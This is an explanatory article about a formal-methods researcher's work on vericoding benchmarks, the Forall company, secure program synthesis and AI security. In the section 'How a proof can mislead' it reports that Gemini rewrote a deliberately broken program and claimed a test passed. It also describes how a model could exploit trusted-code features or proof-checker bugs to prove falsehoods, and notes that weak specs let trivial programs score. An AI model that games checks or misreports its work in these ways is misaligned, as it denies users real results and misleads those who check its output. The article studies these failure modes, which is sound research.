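The benchmark has 12,504 specs, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. FVAPPS supplied 4,715 of the Lean specs. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds hints to the code and an automatic solver works out the rest of the proof. Lean proofs usually need more of the steps written out.

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models and gave them five tries at most tasks. They reported FVAPPS separately from the other Lean tasks:

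| Tasks | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean, without FVAPPS | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |
| FVAPPS | 42% | 38% (GPT-5) |

The paper's headline rates of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so no single model did that well. The differences between languages don't seem to come from the mix of tasks, because the rates on the problems from VERINA alone were similar, at 87% in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean.

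Lean had the lowest success rate even though AI systems were already using it to prove difficult mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' Lean training data was mostly mathematics and included little code verification. Their scaffolding also showed the models the state of a Lean proof only five times per task, while a person writing Lean sees it constantly. The result fits Dougherty's 2024 warning that success in mathematics might not carry over to software.

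Bursuc and colleagues separated out FVAPPS because its weaker specs allow more trivial solutions. They also didn't run its unit tests, so the zero program would have counted as a success. GPT-5 scored three times as high on FVAPPS as the next-best model, but it is unclear how much of its score came from such programs. Other sources had bad specs too. Of the solved tasks the team inspected by hand, about 9% had specs that were too weak and another 15% were poorly translated from another language.

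The team also measured progress on DafnyBench, an older set of 782 Dafny programs with the hints removed. They report a rise from 68% to 96% in a little over a year, though the first figure is one model's score and the second combines the scores of several. The best single model reached 89%, still a large improvement. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that DafnyBench doesn't fully test whether a model can repair a spec or construct proofs within a large codebase.

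### Scores in 2026

The 2026 results are mostly for VERINA, CLEVER and newer benchmarks, and they are much higher. By the end of 2025, the AI prover Aristotle had already settled 96.8% of VERINA, according to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*. For each problem, Aristotle had to determine whether the supplied program met its spec. It proved that 160 did and 23 did not, so VERINA's careful reviewers had missed some mistakes as well. In one problem, the program picks the most common numbers in a list, and the spec is wrong when there is a tie. By May 2026, another prover, Aleph, had reached 100%, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026).

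*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys et al., 2026) points out that VERINA's specs often contain the computation they ask for, which makes some problems easier than they look. For example, one problem is to count the numbers in a list that are below a threshold, and its spec includes a formula that counts them. A model can copy the formula into its program, and the proof is then trivial. Gloeckle and colleagues prevented this by requiring programs that compute the answer step by step, without such formulas. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74% of VERINA.

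On CLEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 of the 161 problems by the benchmark's own rule, up from one in the original tests, though it had more time and better tools than the original models. Many of the remaining failures were due to the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues also counted successes where Claude's own spec was a defensible reading of the English, and they left out four impossible problems, two of which depended on open mathematical conjectures. By this count, Claude succeeded on 151 of 157 problems, or 96%.

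Models scored lower again on harder problems. For *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,006 problems from programming competitions and had models solve them in Rust and Verus. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 98% of the problems, correct specs for 57% and correct proofs for 14%. It got all three right for 7%. Those scores date from May 2026, so newer models may well do better.

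Xie and colleagues also tested whether each spec rejects wrong answers, a check that FVAPPS lacked. They generated many incorrect outputs and found 60 incomplete specs that had passed human review. One problem was to find the first and last positions of a number in a list, and its spec had accepted positions −9 and −8.

These results are encouraging for Dougherty's bet on AI provers, but they are limited because most vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, a tiny fraction of the size of seL4. Some evidence comes from larger programs. Aleph scored 94% on VeriSoftBench, a set of 100 verification tasks from real-world software. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), which cites both of Dougherty's benchmarks, describes agents that made Lean functions and whole applications more efficient and proved that the changes were correct.

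### Doubts about evaluations

Dougherty built benchmarks while doubting much of the case for them. In their note about funders' enthusiasm for evals, they granted that good measurements were better than working from "vibes" and could help persuade policymakers. But they also criticized scores that depend on elaborate prompting, and that criticism applies to the FVAPPS baseline, which relied on worked examples and dozens of retries.

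They also worried that companies could use a safety test as a target for making models more dangerous. Someone at an AI company had shown them an internal document about tests for dangerous abilities, on which a high score could block a model's release. Dougherty asked how the company knew that a competitor wouldn't aim for a high score, and was told that the company would give the test an evil-sounding name. A member of the team behind WMDP, a test that covers dangerous biological knowledge, replied that the team had shared this worry. The team had mixed in less harmful questions so that the score wouldn't be a precise guide to making a model dangerous, and experts at AI companies had then criticised it for including too much harmless material.

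Dougherty also saw a benchmark they had recently released, almost certainly FVAPPS, as a source of training data, calling it "secretly a synthetic data play". Anyone who tried to score well on it would produce programs and proofs, which could then train specialised models to do such tasks with little prompting and no supporting software. Weak specs are a problem for this plan too, because a model trained on solutions to the election puzzle could learn to return zero unless somebody runs the unit tests first.

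## What is Dougherty doing now?

Dougherty works at Forall, also known as Forall LLC or Forall R&D. Most of their current work is based on the hope that AI systems will soon write secure software along with proofs that it is secure. They publish a newsletter on the subject, organise people who want to work on it, and look for ways to use it to protect AI developers from attack. The one funded experiment they have reported from Forall had a negative result.

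### Forall

On its GitHub page, Forall describes itself as a small contractor "bridging the cultures between AI and formal methods". It wants to harden infrastructure and build cloud software that can withstand the most capable state attackers. Its first step is to make evals and training environments for AI models, much as Dougherty had hoped FVAPPS would supply training data. The page dates from November 2025 at the latest and is the earliest public trace of the company. Its code repositories then included "formal-confinement". Around the same time, Dougherty wrote that keeping AI in a box with formal verification was "my whole thing", in an image generator prompt that they printed in the newsletter.

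The GitHub page gives Dougherty as the contact but lists no members or job titles. In 2026, Dougherty was hiring and reporting research results for Forall in online posts and comments, the latest of which appeared by September. Forall's funders and clients aren't public. Dougherty has said only that they sent their last couple of grant proposals to several funders, changing the funder's name in the title each time, and that one funder paid despite receiving the draft addressed to Manifund.

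No public record shows whether Dougherty has left the Beneficial AI Foundation, or when. The September 2025 vericoding paper listed the Foundation as Dougherty's affiliation. In 2026, Dougherty wrote about one of its teams in the third person, which suggests they had left but doesn't confirm it.

### A newsletter with three names

Dougherty started the newsletter in July 2024 as *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a name Steve Omohundro suggested. Ben Goldhaber reviewed the first issue and proposed a baseball theme for the artwork. In that issue Dougherty complained that the GSAI papers needed a roadmap that included how many people each part would take, and thanked Evan Miyazono's organisation Atlas Computing for working on one. The newsletter was supposed to be monthly, but by the end of 2024 each issue covered two months.

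In the last issue of 2025 Dougherty renamed it *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* and gave three reasons:

- GSAI was "very scifi", and they saw more value in obvious, fairly easy work that nobody would do by default.
- The word "guarantee" didn't suggest the swiss cheese outlook.
- They wanted to connect formal methods to AI security more directly than the GSAI framing allowed.

The same issue announced a grant from a "Funder of Presently Undisclosed Provenance" for communications and strategy on "AI security via formal methods". Dougherty had already used that phrase in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) as the name of a movement, and by spring 2026 it was the newsletter's title.

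The 2026 issues are more urgent. Early in the year, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said in a talk that Anthropic's Claude Opus was better than he was at finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. Dougherty concluded that attackers had the advantage and that people needed to harden software quickly. Dougherty compared the job to preparing for the Y2K bug, which cost $300–600 billion according to a figure they got from Google's Gemini. Everyone had agreed that Y2K was coming and when, but Dougherty doubted that a similar consensus existed now. They gave readers a short script that has Claude attack and patch a codebase in an endless loop, and asked them to try it on their own copies before bothering the maintainers.

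Dougherty also narrowed the newsletter's scope because they could no longer keep up with everything written about AI and formal methods. In *Apr May 2026 AI Security via Formal Methods* (2026), they invited someone else to start a newsletter for the wider field. They acknowledged talk that they weren't doing the best possible job and said they were open to competition or even "a coup".

The newest issue, for June and July 2026, points readers to a job at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. Dougherty admitted that they hadn't written the longer account they had promised of ARIA's £20 million funding call. According to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, the agency will pay three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. Red teams will then attack the software. This comes close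 to testing Dougherty's position directly, since the attackers can target whatever the specs leave out.

### Secure program synthesis

Secure program synthesis means having AI write software together with evidence, such as proofs, that it is correct and secure. Dougherty runs a group chat on the subject with Max von Hippel, a computer scientist who founded the company Benchify. LessWrong's collection *Secure Program Synthesis* includes two posts from 2026 that they wrote together. "How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis", written with Simon Henniger and Evan Miyazono, sets out the problem and lists things to build.

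The AI has to produce a program $S$, a spec $\varphi$ that defines security for that program, and a proof $P$ that the program meets its spec:

$$P \vdash (S \models \varphi).$$

For a program that handles digital money, $\varphi$ might be the property that nobody can spend the same coin twice. The four argue that one can't write $\varphi$ without referring to $S$, because $\varphi$ describes that program's behaviour, so they are sceptical of plans to collect a library of safety properties that would work for any program.

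They consider the spec the hardest part. People leave out kinds of attack they didn't think of, or assume too much about the chip the program runs on. Their example is libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library in which the firm Symbolic Software found serious vulnerabilities. The proofs covered fairly narrow properties, and the vulnerabilities were unrelated to those properties. The four want tools that help people work out what they require of a program. One such tool might run the program in many different ways, ask the user which results look wrong, and infer a spec from the answers. They regard this mostly as a problem of designing tools for people, and knew of no company building AI provers that was working on it.

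The four think those companies may be wrong in their usual assumption that an AI that can prove hard theorems will also be able to verify software. A mathematical theorem usually has a short statement and needs an ingenious proof. For software, the proof steps are mostly routine, but the statement includes a formal description of the whole codebase, so the AI has to keep track of far more material. Mathematicians can also draw on standard definitions in Mathlib, while almost every theorem about a piece of software is new. Finally, a theorem needs proving only once, but programmers change their specs all the time and can't wait days for each updated proof.

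A footnote to the post raises a good objection. A company had recently completed a computer-checked proof about sphere packing that took hundreds of thousands of lines, so AI provers may already have encountered the problem of scale in mathematics. The AI-written proofs of autumn 2026, which run to millions of lines, make that objection much stronger. Software still differs from mathematics in its need for new specs and quick updates, but size alone no longer seems to separate them. The post had no comments as of June 2026.

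The four also want researchers to try formal methods on ordinary software. Formal methods researchers like voting systems and chip designs, which have fairly clear requirements and few connections to other systems. An app like Slack depends on many outside services, and it is harder to say what "correct" means for it. Von Hippel has some experience of this from Benchify, which began by selling code review based on formal methods and gave it up for these reasons.

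Cost is another obstacle. The post describes a hypothetical manager at a four-person startup who would be glad to survive long enough to have a security problem, and who won't pay for proofs to prevent one. It argues in reply that specs could make AI coding faster as well as safer. A detailed spec is a plan, so one agent could split a job into parts, each with its own spec, and hand them to other agents. Specs also describe what code does, and unlike comments they can't go out of date without anyone noticing. The reply to the manager depends on this speedup, which the post calls a "pet theory" and doesn't support with measurements.

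### How a proof can mislead

Dougherty and von Hippel's other post, "Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs", warns against assuming that formally verified code can't be "slop". In one test, they asked an early version of Gemini to write a property test for a sorting program that they had deliberately broken. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version, and reported that the test had passed. An AI prover can similarly prove that its own version of a program is correct instead of checking the original. If the original is in Python, somebody has to translate it into the proof assistant's language, and the proof is about the translation.

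A proof can also rest on an assumption that makes it nearly useless. For example, one might prove that a translation always preserves a program's meaning, provided that the program eventually stops. It is also hard to decide how much of the underlying machine to describe. A proof about a C program may hold only if the compiler and the chip behave as expected, and the Rowhammer attack makes memory chips behave in ways programmers didn't expect. Describing the chip too makes the theorem statement much longer, and somebody has to check it.

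Dougherty and von Hippel also worry in the post that a model might cheat. Proof assistants have features that experts use carefully but that a model under pressure to finish a proof could abuse. For instance, ACL2 lets users mark some code as trusted, and the post links to a proof that 1 + 1 = 3 that uses this feature. Proof assistants also have bugs that let users prove a falsehood, and anything can be proved from a falsehood. Agda's developers had a list of 83 reports of such bugs, 9 of them still open. Dougherty and von Hippel couldn't yet name a case in which an AI had used such a bug to mislead anyone.

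One commenter thought this last problem came from a lack of effort by Lean's developers rather than any basic difficulty, and one of the two authors agreed completely. Later events mostly support this view, since Lean users can now run Joachim Breitner's verified checker.

Another commenter made a stronger objection, that programmers could write their software in Lean from the start. That would remove the risk of a mistranslation and leave only the ordinary risk of a compiler bug. The reply was that most people who program with AI will stay with Python and TypeScript, because they can read the code and the models work well in those languages. But that prediction rests on programmers' habits, which matter less if AI writes nearly all the code. However, writing in Lean wouldn't help with a bad spec, and Dougherty and von Hippel still consider specs one of the main bottlenecks.

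### Who will fix the world's software?

Dougherty's plan to harden infrastructure would be expensive. In *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?*, the pseudonymous writer niplav (2025) estimated that having AI fix most vulnerabilities in the free software that the internet depends on would cost a median of about $1.9 billion, with a 90% interval from $31 million to $168 billion. The mean was about $140 billion, because the cost is enormous in a small share of the scenarios. niplav thought these figures were too low, since they leave out human supervisors and testing equipment. For comparison, one EU programme for open-source software spent about €337 million between 2018 and 2025.

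niplav considered the question of who would pay to be the most serious open problem. The others were that volunteer maintainers can review only so many patches, and that software can't fully fix flaws in hardware. Dougherty replied in the newsletter that they were "almost centrally the guy" niplav was arguing with. Their answer to the maintainers was to offer proofs along with the patches. A maintainer who distrusts AI-written code could help write the spec, and would then need to trust only the spec and the proof checker. niplav pointed out that this adds to the bill, recalling that the proofs for some verified systems were more than ten times as long as the code.

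At the time, Dougherty doubted that the project was worth the money, because open-source software was already fairly secure. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had disclosed only 18 vulnerabilities in 2024. niplav answered that curl is an old project with an unusually dedicated developer. By 2026, Dougherty was calling niplav's post one of the five best of 2025 and urging readers to start patching. AI had become better at finding vulnerabilities, so the older counts, which included only vulnerabilities that had already been found, were a poor guide to how secure software was.

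However, the best results so far don't clearly support using proofs. The company AISLE used AI, apparently without formal methods, to find twelve unknown vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. In *Flipping the eval on its head* (2026), Dougherty treats the value of proofs as an open question and proposes a way to test it. An ordinary eval gives different models the same task. Dougherty would keep the attacking model the same and have it try to break rival versions of one program, such as an old OpenSSL with AI-written patches, the same code with proofs added, and a new version written in Lean. A leaderboard would show which version was hardest to break.

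Dougherty, von Hippel and a third collaborator, Alok, built a small example at a hackathon. It compares how container runtimes, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer, hold up when attacked by different models. Their very preliminary data favoured gVisor. In FVAPPS, a weak spec makes a program look better than it is. This approach avoids that problem because an attacker doesn't have to read the spec.

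Forall's negative result was about fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that expose a bug. The harness is the code that feeds those inputs to the program. Forall received funding to test whether AI could make fuzzing much more powerful by rapidly improving the harness while the fuzzer runs. Dougherty concluded that the idea "isn't super powerful". By September 2026 they had not published a write-up, though they said they needed to. Until they do, others can't tell which programs and models Forall tried, or whether a newer model might succeed.

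### Security Level 5

Forall also works towards Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels of protection for AI developers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation defined the levels after identifying 38 ways to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 means withstanding the most capable state attackers, including those who break into buildings, recruit employees or tamper with parts before delivery. No developer currently reaches that level. The Task Force, which Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead, is drafting a standard and building prototypes so that American AI companies could switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

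Formal methods can contribute to only part of this, since a proof about software doesn't protect against a bribed employee. Forall's stated aim is an SL5-grade "cloud stack", the layers of software that run other people's programs in a data centre. In 2026 Dougherty advertised for someone with a background in logic or formal methods to do SL5 work. The job was to combine existing parts and get the result to a user, which sounds more like engineering than research. They added that there might soon be work on workload verification, checking what computations a data centre is running. Dougherty has also used muInference in a network simulation. muInference is a minimal system for running AI models on top of the verified seL4 kernel. Dougherty hasn't said who pays for Forall's SL5 work or whether any AI company uses it.

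Some of this work would protect AI development that Dougherty doesn't approve of. *AI Security is Harm Reduction* (2026) argues that AI companies will pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, whether or not Dougherty approves, so "it might as well be secure". Dougherty compares securing it to giving clean needles to drug users, as activists in Philadelphia did in the early 1990s to prevent AIDS. Opponents said the activists were condoning drug use. The comparison would fail if being able to protect dangerous models made companies more willing to build them, a possibility Dougherty doesn't discuss.

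### Money and short projects

In autumn 2025 Dougherty warned that the venture capital invested in formal methods "doesn't turn into AI security gains by default". They expected most of the new AI mathematics companies to move into software in 2026, because investors would want a product, and offered to bet on it. At least two, Harmonic and Logical Intelligence, now report results on verified code. Logical Intelligence's customers appeared to be in cryptocurrency, which fits the warning, since a company can make money from verified software without protecting AI developers or power grids. Dougherty repeated the warning in early 2026, asking readers to assume that the new tools wouldn't reach AI security and inviting them to prove that assumption wrong by doing the work.

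They also proposed a new kind of organisation to do it. Focused research organisations (FROs) are nonprofits that try to solve one technical problem in about four to seven years and then close. Mike Dodds, who works at the verification company Galois, is setting one up to help people write specs. Dougherty thinks AI is changing the world too quickly for anyone to plan five years of focused work, and suggests "microFROs" that would last 90 to 200 days. That might suit a single experiment like the fuzzing test, but it seems too short for verified infrastructure, which somebody has to maintain as the software changes.

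Dougherty helped to organise a four-month fellowship in secure program synthesis, held from June to October 2026 by Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and fellowships. According to Apart Research's *The Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon*, the best teams from a preceding hackathon could apply, and Dodds was one of the mentors. The research topics on offer were close to the agenda in the posts: getting specs out of people and documents, checking them, comparing programs written from the same spec, and attacking proof tools. Dougherty and von Hippel had looked for a funder to pay the fellows, but the places were unpaid by default.
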